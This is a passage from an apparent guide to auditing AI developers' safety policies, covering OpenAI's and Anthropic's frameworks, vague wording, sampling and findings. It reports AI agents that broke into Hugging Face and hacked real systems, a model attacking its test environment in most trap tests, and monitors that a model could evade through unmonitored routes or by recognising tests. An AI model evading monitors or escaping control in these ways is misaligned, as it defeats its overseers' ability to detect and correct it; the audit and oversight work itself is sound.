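OpenAI set out its requirements in the same September 1 post where it announced that it had met them. Its safeguards had to "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra for serious attacks, and to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took by itself. The wording of the second requirement is disputed. The timing of the post doesn't prove that OpenAI fitted the requirements to the results, but the auditor would ask for the internal version of the requirements and check that it predates the test results.

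The auditor would also have to decide when the duty to protect development began. Astra could presumably do these things before anyone measured them, so OpenAI was developing a Critical model for some time without knowing it. The framework can't sensibly require safeguards for an unknown capability, but it can require frequent testing. OpenAI acted on suspicion. It had already paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It then continued smaller work under stricter controls but held back its large training runs for future versions. It restarted the largest on August 28, after putting new security requirements in place. The auditor can check that order by comparing the training system's logs with the dated approval of the requirements. If the run restarted before the approval, OpenAI's account is wrong.

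**Effectiveness.** OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The clearest of its supporting figures come from a jailbreak test set, on which Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cybersecurity requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

The auditor can rerun that test and confirm the figures, but OpenAI has not said what refusal rate would be enough. Astra let through 8.5% of the requests, compared with 41% for the older model, but each failure could do more harm because Astra is more capable of carrying out attacks. "Safer than our last model" is also a weaker standard than Anthropic's, because OpenAI reported the comparison without promising to maintain it.

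The refusal rate also covers only one layer, the model itself. OpenAI also runs classifiers around the model and looks for abuse afterwards, so the full system should stop more than 91.5%. Multiplying the layers' failure rates would not show how much more, because a request that gets past the model may also be more likely to get past the classifiers. The auditor would ask for a test of the whole system as customers use it.

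To test for the model's own misbehaviour, OpenAI built traps modelled on the Hugging Face incident. It gave the models very hard or impossible tasks and left them a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. How much weight this difference deserves depends on the number of tests, since no attempts in 100 tests would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. The auditor would also check whether OpenAI had trained Astra on similar traps, since the company worried about that kind of contamination in its capability tests.

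**Coverage.** OpenAI reported that it monitors Astra for misaligned actions both inside the company and in its products. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before it continues. Elsewhere, including the API, the task simply stops. The company limited the model's most advanced security abilities to a small group of testers at first. Here an auditor could verify:

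- that the monitor screened as many requests as the servers handled, for each product and for internal use
- that only approved testers had the looser settings, and when each received them
- that the stricter isolation and the encryption of saved copies of the model, two of the restrictions listed in Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), were working on the dates that matter
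- that OpenAI published an account of the safeguards with the launch, and that it matches what the Safety Advisory Group saw. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that the company planned to release such Safeguards Reports with each new model.

She would have to repeat the coverage checks after the launch, because each new product that runs on Astra is another route to the same Critical model. On September 29, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on it. An always-on agent may be working while its user is away, so the auditor would want to see what happens when the monitor pauses a task and nobody is there to review it.

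## Vague wording and decisions left to the company

Words such as "promptly", "adequate" and "regularly" have complicated almost every test so far. Some cause only a minor problem, which an auditor can fix by agreeing on a number of days, but others let the company decide whether a promise applies at all. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they scored use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for actions as significant as pausing development. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, and their thresholds often use words like "severe" that nobody can measure.

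### Five kinds of vague wording

How to fix a vague clause depends on what makes it vague. The table gives one clause for each kind of vagueness, from version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP or version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Kind | Clause | What the auditor can't tell from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined degree | Anthropic publishes an analysis of a new public model if it is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed | How much more capable is enough |
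| Soft verb | Anthropic "will aim to minimize redactions" in its Risk Reports | What would count as failing |
| Trigger the company determines | A model is "highly capable" only "if we conclude that it crosses the threshold" for automated research | Whether the duty applies when nobody has reached a conclusion |
| Requirement that moves with competitors | If a rival releases a dangerous system, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" | Which level OpenAI required on a given day |
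| Power to interpret | The RSO's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" | Which reading staff were following |

Vague terms of degree are the easiest to fix, because the company can add a number. Anthropic does this elsewhere in the same policy, where "competitive costs" means within a factor of five and a "small number" of leading weapons specialists means, for example, hundreds. It gives no number for "significantly more capable", although whether the public gets an analysis of a new model depends on that phrase.

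When a company says it will "aim" to do something, it promises only to try. Anthropic could redact half of a report and still have aimed to redact as little as possible. But an auditor can test the effort by asking who reviewed each redaction, whether they considered a shorter one, and whether anyone ever restored a passage.

Letting a company decide whether a duty applies creates a problem of incentives as well as evidence. If the duty is burdensome, the company has a reason to decide that it doesn't apply. According to Williams and Freund, this was part of Anthropic's case for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Crossing a threshold could have meant very costly protections or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. The rewrite reduced the burden that a declaration would bring, but the company still decides whether to make one.

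Clauses about competitors have tended to become broader. Williams and Freund trace Anthropic's back to 2023, when the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic's current promises about competitors mostly commit it instead to adding protections when rivals do, but the company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. An auditor can test what the company knew about its rivals, but usually not whether it was right. OpenAI's clause gives an auditor more to check, because the company must "rigorously confirm" what the rival did and share information showing that its own safeguards remain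 stronger, and both steps should leave records.

Someone has to have the power to interpret a policy, or unclear wording would hold up work. The problem at Anthropic is that the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) both interprets the policy and approves releases under it, and the policy doesn't require the RSO to record these interpretations, so they can change without anyone noticing.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

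GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026, was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the classification was a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had skipped safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group also alleged a breach of SB 53, a California law that enforces the frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Nolan (2026) reported the dispute for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

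The argument depends on two columns of one table in the Preparedness Framework. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column includes protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. The column next to it describes the risks that attackers could automate their work and do much more of it, and that a model could get around OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitoring. The sentence about the second risk opens with "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without a human directing it.

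OpenAI answered that the safeguards are necessary only when a model has both abilities. It had used proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, to conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

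OpenAI's reading is defensible. The safeguards in the list seem to address the risks listed beside them, and protections against a misaligned model address the risk that depends on autonomy. But a reader would look for the rule in the safeguards column, and only one of the two conditions appears there. For a public statement of what the company will do, the plain reading seems better.

OpenAI's interpretation also makes a required protection depend on an ability that the company admits it has no definitive way to measure. OpenAI was cautious about cybersecurity, applying the High safeguards despite lacking proof. But on autonomy, it accepted proxy tests as enough to leave protections out.

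Much of the public argument concerned the release, but the clause is about internal use, so an auditor would begin with records of how many OpenAI staff and automated systems were using the model, and for what. If internal use was small, OpenAI complied on either reading. Otherwise, the auditor would look for evidence that the company held its interpretation before February. Drafting notes from April 2025 that included the autonomy condition would suggest bad drafting rather than a breach. A second table in the framework, under long-range autonomy, lists a misalignment safeguards report as the response for models that are High in any category. OpenAI had treated earlier models as High in biology, so the auditor could also check whether it wrote these reports for them, which would show how it understood its own rules before anyone challenged it.

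No regulator appears to have ruled on the claim. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported no regulatory decision either. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told her that the models behind the break-in clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were.

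Those models were newer, so they don't prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, but they show a weakness in this kind of rule. If a protection starts only when the company judges a model capable enough, it will be missing whenever the company judges that capability too low. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

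The July argument also exposed a gap in the rule for Critical models. OpenAI promises to halt development until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt ends once OpenAI has described these measures in writing, even if nobody has built them. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI promises safeguards during development, so an auditor should record both commitments and not accept the written description as proof that the safeguards are in place.

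### Whether OpenAI's framework guarantees anything

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) goes further than the Midas Project and argues that OpenAI could hardly break the framework at all. The paper uses affordance analysis, a method for studying what an object lets particular people do. The method classes a locked door as a refusal and a "staff only" sign as a request. Demands and refusals are the strongest categories because nobody can get around them. Requests and encouragement are weaker, and "allow" is neutral.

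They applied these labels to the framework's clauses for three sets of people: the CEO or the CEO's designate, the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. They also compared the risks that OpenAI tracks with the 24 categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue built from published research. They reached three results:

- The framework requests evaluation of a small minority of risks, leaving 21 of the 24 categories without priority, and demands evaluation of none.
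- It encourages OpenAI to deploy models of "Medium" capability without extra safeguards, because OpenAI dropped that label from its scale.
- It allows the CEO to bypass the Safety Advisory Group or reject its advice, with the board's oversight only a request.

The title's claim is stronger than this evidence supports. Coggins and colleagues argue that nothing in the framework is a demand, in large part because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard no company's written policy could guarantee anything, so the result reveals little about OpenAI's wording. They also apply the standard inconsistently, since they class the rule that the Safety Advisory Group can't block the CEO as a refusal, although it is in the same PDF.

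Their point about the CEO holds up better, because it would be true even if everyone at OpenAI followed the framework. The company promises not to deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk, but the CEO can decide what is sufficient, even against the advice of the group that studied the question. A breach is possible in principle, but an auditor would find it very hard to prove.

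Two parts of the analysis may be out of date. SB 53 took effect after the paper came out, and Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically study how the framework interacts with regulation. They question the board committee's independence because the CEO co-leads it, but their source is OpenAI's 2024 announcement of the committee's creation, so an auditor should check who sits on it now.

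The method is still useful for building a register. For each clause, the auditor can ask whether the person it names could do the opposite and still comply. If so, she should list the clause as a permission, whatever verb the company used.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have replaced the framework that Coggins and colleagues studied, though it announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting it. On September 28, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI described new requirements for training and wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It described those practices in more detail in a November 18 post but didn't present a new framework. The separate Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties, doesn't replace the older document either. An auditor working in late 2026 would therefore still test against the April 2025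 text, including the wording at issue over GPT-5.3-Codex, even though OpenAI now does a good deal that the text doesn't mention.

### What the auditor can do with a vague clause

Under the Global Internal Audit Standards, an auditor who finds management's criteria inadequate has to identify suitable ones in discussion with the board or senior management, rather than substitute her own preferences. Which of the two she consults matters when she is testing senior managers' own decisions. At Anthropic, for example, the CEO and the RSO approve Risk Reports, so she would discuss an unclear clause about approvals with the board.

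That discussion usually produces a recorded interpretation. It should quote the clause and its version, state the chosen and rejected readings, give the reasons, and include the date and the name of whoever agreed to it. If OpenAI had published one in 2025 on whether misalignment safeguards depend on autonomy, the February dispute would have been about whether the rule was good enough rather than what the rule was.

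The policy's owner usually helps to write the recorded interpretation of a clause, and may prefer a lenient reading. The auditor can reduce this problem by writing down, before she meets the owner, how an ordinary reader would understand the clause. If they can't agree, she takes both readings to the board. Because a private interpretation doesn't change what the public was led to expect, she should report both results if the company passes on the agreed reading but fails on the ordinary reader's.

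A measurable stand-in sometimes works better than a discussion of what a vague term means. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy set the trigger for a full reassessment at a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, or six months of accumulated improvements after training, rather than leaving teams to decide when a model had changed enough. An auditor can check numbers like these. But a stand-in can stop matching what it stands for. A model might gain a dangerous skill from a small amount of specialised training, well short of a fourfold increase. Staff can also avoid a reassessment by stopping a training run just below the threshold.

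When a clause uses soft verbs or relies on judgment, the auditor can test whether the company documented its reasons. This takes little effort and works for almost any clause, but a company can pass with bad reasons as easily as with good ones. The auditor can make the test harder by requiring that the document predate the decision, address the strongest evidence on the other side, and be consistent with how the company decided similar cases. If Anthropic had judged one model "significantly more capable" because of a certain gain in its test results, it would need to either analyze a later model with the same gain or explain why it didn't.

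Anthropic's rules on external review include a reasonable-expert test, which depends on what a competent outsider would conclude. A Risk Report is "significantly redacted" if the public version omits information that "a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important", so that its readers couldn't tell whether they agree with the conclusions. However, a report counts as significantly redacted if the RSO, the CEO, the board or the Trust judges that it is. Any one of them can therefore trigger a review, but none of them has to consult an outside researcher.

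The auditor could give three researchers the public version, then the full one, and have each decide separately whether the public version was enough. She would set the rule in advance that two votes out of three decide the matter. The test costs money and requires showing outsiders very sensitive material. Experts also disagree, as METR and Anthropic did over the early warning threshold. A split vote would be informative, but it wouldn't be a firm basis for reporting a breach.

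If none of these works, the auditor can report that the clause isn't auditable. She should explain why, propose auditable wording, and avoid implying that the company passed. This is better than a strained test, but the board learns nothing about what the company did, and a company that prefers vague promises might be comfortable with the result. So the auditor should also describe the relevant events. "We could not determine whether this model was significantly more capable, and nobody recorded a view before its release" is more useful to a board than a line in an appendix listing untestable clauses.

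### Making "double the rate of progress" testable

Anthropic has publicly rewritten its threshold for automated research twice, which makes the clause a good one to examine. Besides full replacement of its researchers, the threshold covers a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The table compares Anthropic's definitions of that acceleration.

| Version of the RSP | Baseline | What has to happen | Future acceleration |
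|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (February 24, 2026) | AI progress in 2018–2024 | AI compresses two years of it into one | Not part of the quoted definition |
| 3.1 (April 2, 2026) | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions | Progress in aggregate capabilities doubles, plausibly in large part through automation | "Could" follow if the trend continues |
| 3.4 (July 8, 2026) | That expected rate, and also the fastest rate observed over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions | Progress doubles against both, with the same condition on the cause | "Seems likely" to follow |

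Readers noticed that the definition in version 3.0 could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. The difference is large, since doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled on the pace of progress and added the example of effective scale growing ninefold at the baseline pace and 81-fold at double the pace.

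The clarification in Version 3.1 removed one ambiguity but made another part harder to test. It compared progress with what would have happened without AI's help, which nobody can observe, instead of naming a period that anyone could study, as Version 3.0 had.

Suppose effective scale grows ninefold in a year, and the company estimates that it would have grown threefold without AI tools. Two years at that slower rate would give 3 × 3 = 9, so progress has doubled against the version 3.1 baseline. If the company had estimated fourfold growth instead, doubling would require 4 × 4 = 16, and ninefold growth would fall short. The result therefore depends on the company's estimate of growth without AI tools, which can't be measured directly.

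Version 3.4 partly repairs this by adding an observed baseline. If the fastest earlier stretch was also ninefold a year, meeting the threshold now takes 81-fold growth in a year, so ninefold growth falls well short. Anthropic made the change after further discussion of the threshold, which it admitted was hard to pin down. It wants to catch the onset of dramatic self-improvement, so a constant or slowing pace shouldn't count, even if the pace would have been far slower without AI. That aim is reasonable, and the baseline gives an auditor a number to check. But the change also makes the threshold harder to reach, so she would want to know whether anyone had estimated, before July 8, that Anthropic's models met the older definition.

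The clause is still not a test. Harrow, the invented company with Anthropic's rules, could turn it into one with these steps:

1. Every quarter, staff calculate effective scale as computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, always by the same method.
2. Harrow fixes its observed baseline at ninefold growth a year, and keeps the calculation behind that figure.
3. Staff compare the last six months with the limit. Since 81-fold in a year is the same rate as ninefold in six months, the limit is nine.
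4. The head of research writes down the growth expected over the next twelve months. Anthropic's wording covers progress that the company will "observe or expect", so a forecast of 81-fold or more also counts.
5. If the result is doubtful, Harrow treats the limit as reached unless the RSO gives written reasons for not doing so.
6. Within ten days the RSO signs a dated determination, positive or negative, covering the cause of any acceleration and whether it is likely to continue.

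The fifth step matters because estimates of algorithmic efficiency are rough. If staff measure ninefold growth in six months but could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the true figure lies between 4.5 and 18. At that pace, growth over a year would be between 20-fold and 324-fold, or about 1.4 to 2.6 times the baseline rate. Without a rule for such cases, Harrow could choose whichever end of the range suited it.

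The auditor can check the first five steps by recalculating the figures and comparing dates. These steps cover the observed baseline but not the expected rate without AI, which remains an estimate. To assess that estimate, and whether the automation of research was a "plausible" cause, she would have to rely on documented reasons or an outside expert.

Effective scale is only a stand-in for capability. If Harrow's models improve mainly because of something the formula omits, such as better training data, progress could double without reaching the limit. Anthropic relied partly on its expectations of future models when it reported in November that it had met this threshold, so an auditor there would examine those forecasts at least as closely as the measurements.

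OpenAI describes its Critical level of self-improvement more concretely. One way to reach that level is to produce a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies a baseline of about 20 weeks. An auditor could use this criterion once the company had agreed on what makes an improvement "generational" and how many months "several" means.

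### The case for flexible wording

Companies have good reasons to keep some discretion. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may be pragmatic while the technical questions remain so uncertain, although they think it limits what outsiders can check. Anthropic's first policy shows how precise rules can go wrong. In the 2024 review that recorded the late evaluations, Anthropic also found that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It thought the three-month cycle encouraged rushed testing, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

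Some of the old numerical requirements couldn't be tested reliably with the science of the time. Anthropic had to show that its current models were at least a sixfold increase in scale below each capability threshold. Its evaluations in one area weren't designed to establish that margin, and the company admitted that its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. An auditor working only from the policy would have reported a breach, even though nobody knew how to comply. Anthropic also found that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. A rule that specifies the tests can keep a company using an old one after its researchers have built a better one.

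But this experience supports flexibility less than it may seem to. Anthropic replaced the three-month deadline with a six-month one, which is just as precise. The sixfold margin is a stronger example, because Anthropic dropped the number and asked instead for informal estimates of how further scaling would affect results. The evidence also comes from Anthropic's own account of its shortfalls. Anthropic concluded from the same review that it also needed to track its compliance better, and vaguer wording would make that harder.

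A framework can also leave a decision to the company but limit how the company uses that discretion. OpenAI's clause on competitors lets the company decide whether to lower its requirements, but it must announce publicly that it has done so. Anthropic could treat "significantly more capable" in a similar way. It could promise an analysis of every new public model unless the RSO records before the release why the model isn't significantly more capable, and list all such decisions in the next Risk Report. The RSO would have the same discretion as before, but an auditor could check whether each release had an analysis or a record, and readers could see how often the company used the exception.

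A defender of flexible wording might object that staff who expect an auditor or a court to read their reasoning may write less of it or have a lawyer write it. This is a real drawback, and a company could make it worse by demanding a memo for every small choice. The duty to record should probably cover only decisions not to run a safeguard, publish a report, or commission a review.

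## Evidence, sampling and the writing of findings

Once an auditor knows what a clause requires, she needs a list of everything it applies to, which auditors call the population. If a company promises that an officer will approve each release, the population is every release in the audit period. She should establish that the list is complete before she tests any items from it.

### Checking that nothing is missing

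An item missing from the auditor's list is a worse problem than an item that fails the test. If an officer approved a release two days late, the auditor can date the failure, ask why it happened and judge how much it mattered. If the release isn't on her list, she reports a clean result without having tested it. Missing items are also more likely to be failures, because a team that launches a model without telling whoever keeps the list has probably not asked for approval either. A larger sample doesn't help, since it is drawn from the same list.

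The auditor should therefore build her own list from sources that the team under test doesn't control. For releases, these include the deployment system, the price list, the model names that customers can call, and contracts with cloud companies that resell the models. She then compares her list with the company's to find items missing from either. She can also check that the number of models in service at the start of the year, plus releases and minus retirements, equals the number in service at the end.

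At Anthropic, an auditor could start with the February 2026 Risk Report, which lists all Claude models by release date in an appendix. She would have to check whether the list includes variants as well as named products. In the same report, Anthropic separately assessed a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and Claude Gov, a government version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Approval matters a good deal for a model that refuses less, but engineers may think of such a variant as a change of settings. For models the company never releases, such as Model 2, she would need a list of every model its machines load.

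Before sampling, an auditor needs a rule for what counts as an item. The post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* sets out a dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, which selected partners could use early. An auditor who listed only general releases would leave out that early access and never test whether it required a risk discussion.

Decisions are harder to list than releases because a decision to do nothing often leaves no record. The auditor can start from the events that should have led to a decision. For example, every model that staff began to use internally should have a matching risk determination.

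The same problem affects lists of incidents, such as the three cases Anthropic reported on July 30 of models hacking real systems. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked what was covered by the 141,006 test runs Anthropic had reviewed, and whether there were any other incidents. Mowshowitz takes the same number to be how many times the models had unintended internet access. An auditor would have to settle which interpretation is right, because she can't judge what a count of three incidents means until she knows which runs Anthropic searched and which it didn't.

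According to the letter, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident, from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. A list drawn only from Anthropic's tests would have omitted it.

### When to test everything and when to sample

An auditor should test both Risk Reports that Anthropic published between February and August 2026, along with every release, policy change and report of noncompliance, because there are few of each and a single failure could be serious. Sampling makes sense for large populations, such as staff permissions, exemptions from a classifier, or transcripts that someone has to read. Even then, the auditor may not need to sample, since a program can compare every line of two logs.

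If a fraction p of the items are failures and an auditor picks n items at random, the chance that she sees no failure is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 5%, the chance of seeing none in 59 items is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, so she has just over a 95% chance of finding at least one. With a failure rate of 1%, she needs 299 items for a 95% chance. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a good approximation of the number of items needed.

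The formula assumes that every item on a complete list has the same chance of selection, that each pick is independent of the others, and that the auditor recognises a failure when she sees one. If she takes all 59 requests from one afternoon's logs, her result applies only to that afternoon. The formula also assumes that the population is much larger than the sample. Sampling without replacement from a small population gives her a somewhat better chance of finding a failure than the formula predicts.

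Auditors can easily overstate what a clean sample shows. If a sample of 299 items contains no failures, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. In a system that handles a million requests a day, a rate just below 1% would still mean almost 10,000 failures a day.

Random sampling is a poor way to find a failure confined to one route. Suppose a classifier never runs on a route that carries 0.5% of requests. A random sample of 59 requests would miss the fault about 74% of the time, and the auditor would need 598 for a 95% chance of finding it. Testing one request from each route would find it. Software faults are often like this, because one wrong setting affects every request that depends on it. The auditor should therefore split the population by route, customer type or anything else that could have its own settings, and test each part.

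Anthropic uses similar reasoning to argue that its monitors would catch a dangerous model. As Mowshowitz summarises the argument, a model would have to think about causing harm so often that the monitors would catch it at least once. In the formula, n is the number of these occasions and p is the chance of detection on each. But Anthropic also concedes that its monitors miss some agent activity in ways that a sufficiently aware AI could predict. If a model used only unmonitored routes, p would be zero and no number of attempts would expose it. Mowshowitz suggests giving every output, however harmless it looks, some chance of being randomly reviewed.

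### Which evidence to trust

The table ranks kinds of evidence from the least to the most reliable.

| Evidence | What it is good for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and surveys | Learning why something happened and where to look next | People forget, or describe the procedure as it should work |
| Summaries that staff write for the audit | Finding the underlying records | The writer chooses what to leave out |
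| Minutes, emails and signed forms from the time | Showing what people knew and decided | Someone can backdate or edit them |
| Records that customers or vendors hold | Confirming dates and access | They cover only the outsider's part of events |
| System logs | Showing what happened throughout the period | Someone can switch off logging or alter the log |
| Tests that the auditor repeats herself | Showing whether a control works | They show that it works today, not that it worked in March |

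The order is a guide to reliability, but a less reliable source may be the only one for a particular point. A log can show that a model went live before the approval, but usually only a person can explain why. The auditor would also trust a log less if the team she is testing could edit it.

Staff testimony can be weak evidence. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, METR judged that Anthropic's survey of 16 of its staff gave little evidence about risk, because of the survey's size and the way Anthropic had framed it. Even if 16 randomly chosen people all agreed, up to about 17% of their colleagues could disagree, at 95% confidence.

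*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, though Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels aren't yet feasible. The scale is for outside auditors, but an internal auditor could also tell the board which of her conclusions depend on unverified statements.

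### Evidence that the company's own models produce

AI models now write or summarise much of the evidence at AI companies, and at Anthropic they do most of the reading of the monitoring logs. According to Mowshowitz, an automated second stage filters the monitors' alerts before staff review about 50 cases a week. The filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the genuine alerts, so an auditor can't treat the alerts that reach staff as a full list of incidents.

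In its RSP, Anthropic warns that models may come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessments while also being capable of "deception, manipulation and obfuscation of evidence". It recommends that developers then carefully consider whether much of their key evidence is suspect. This advice is in the column of recommendations for the industry, under the automated-research threshold, so Anthropic hasn't promised to follow it. An auditor therefore can't use it as a criterion, but she has good reason to follow it now because Anthropic's models already produce some of the evidence she would use.

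Anthropic's August Risk Report includes Claude Mythos 5's review of the draft. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. The model called the draft candid and largely faithful, but also wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It thought Anthropic could have published an abstracted account of an incident that the company redacted in full. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them.

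An auditor should give the model's criticisms of the draft more weight than its praise. According to the model's review, a mechanism for excluding data had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. She can check both claims against the training records without relying on the model. The review also described the decision to raise the risk rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", which gives her a reason to ask for the dissenting arguments. The general verdict that the draft was faithful is much harder to check. It also came from a model whose own risks the draft assessed, a conflict acknowledged at the start of the review.

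If she has to rely on a model's reading of a large set of records, she can limit the damage from a bad one:

- Keep a copy of the raw records that no model can alter.
- Record the model's version and instructions, so that someone else can repeat the work.
- Have people read a random sample of the items that the model did not flag, because its misses will be there.
- Plant known examples among the records and count how many the model flags.

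If the model flags all 59 planted examples, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of items like them. But real cases may be subtler than the planted ones, and a model that recognises the test might perform well only then. Anthropic says that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Using a model from another developer would reduce the conflict of interest, though it might have the same blind spots.

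Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI-powered summaries to give auditors the substance of material too sensitive to share. If the company's own model writes the summary, it deserves no more trust than one written by the company's staff.

### What goes into a finding

A finding has five parts: the criterion, what the auditor found, the cause, the effect and a recommended change. The auditor states the criterion with the version of the policy and any recorded interpretation, and gives evidence for what she found. The cause takes the most work. Writing that staff forgot to get a signature only repeats what happened, so the auditor also has to explain why the system let them launch without one.

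She also assigns each commitment she tested one of four results:

1. The company complied.
2. It deviated and disclosed the deviation.
3. It deviated without disclosing it.
4. The auditor can't test the commitment as written.

The difference between the second and third results matters because the board and the public rely on the company's description of its practices. Disclosure should count only if the company made it where the policy requires and before the auditor raised the matter. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover noteworthy deviations, including temporary ones, and explain what they imply for overall risk, so just mentioning a deviation wouldn't be enough. Because the company can generally wait until the next Risk Report to disclose a deviation, an auditor who finds one between reports should state the date by which disclosure is due.

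If Anthropic discloses a deviation from a Risk Report in this way, the deviation breaks no promise, but the auditor should still record it separately from full compliance because the board needs to know that a protection changed.

An auditor should call a commitment untestable only when its wording is the problem. If the wording is clear but the company kept no records, she should find that the company can't show it complied. If a company complied with 25 commitments, broke 5 and has 10 that nobody can test, "83% compliance" is correct for the 30 she could test but gives the board a flattering picture, so she should report all three numbers.

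### A hypothetical finding

The events in this example are invented and separate from the earlier ones. Harrow, the invented developer, promises that its RSO will approve every release. Harrow and its auditor have agreed and recorded that approval must come before anyone outside the company can use the model, and that a variant with different refusal behaviour counts as a release.

Harrow's register lists 13 releases for the year. Harrow had 9 models in service in January and retired 6, so it should have 16 in December (9 + 13 − 6), but its servers run 17. On September 3, Harrow gave 30 security firms the extra model, a variant that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests. The auditor now has 14 releases and tests them all. The RSO approved 12 before launch and 2 after.

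One late approval was for a model that Harrow released on May 8. The RSO was travelling and signed the approval on May 11. Harrow told the board that month and disclosed the lapse in its next Risk Report, which came out in November. The other late approval was for the September variant. The RSO signed it on September 24, two days after the safety team first tested the variant. In the November report, Harrow described the May approval as the only late one.

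If the auditor had sampled 5 of the 13 releases on the register, she would have had a 62% chance (8 ÷ 13) of finding no late approval. Testing all 13 would have turned up the May release but not the more serious September one.

| Part | The auditor's text |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The RSO approves every release. Under the recorded interpretation, approval comes before any outside access, and variants with different refusal behaviour count as releases. |
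| What the auditor found | The RSO approved 12 of 14 releases before launch, one 3 days after launch and one 21 days after. The register omitted the last of these. |
| Cause | Engineers can launch a model without an approval. Nobody could sign for the RSO in May. In September, engineers treated the variant as a change of settings. |
| Effect | Thirty firms used a less restricted model for 19 days before Harrow tested it. The tests found no unacceptable risk, and the auditor found no misuse. Harrow's Risk Report gives the wrong number of late approvals. |
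| Recommendation | By March 31, the head of engineering should make the deployment system block any launch without a signed approval, and the board should name a deputy for the RSO. Harrow should correct the Risk Report within two weeks. |
| Result | May: deviated and disclosed. September: deviated without disclosure. |
| Rating | High |

Harrow's audit unit had defined its ratings before the work began. The unit rates a finding high if a model reached outsiders without a check for severe risks, or if the company seriously misinformed the board or the public. It rates a finding moderate if another control would probably have caught the problem, and low if the problem could hardly have affected safety. The September release meets both criteria for a high rating. The May release alone would have been rated moderate, because the safety team had finished its tests before the launch.

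Harrow's head of product objects that 12 of 14 approvals were on time and that nobody came to harm. The auditor should keep the rating, because nobody at Harrow knew on September 3 what the tests would show. But the objection has some merit, because an auditor who rates findings by what might have happened can imagine a disaster behind any missing form. Defining the ratings in advance limits this risk. A better argument for a lower rating is that only 30 vetted firms had access, and the auditor should include it in the report with management's response.

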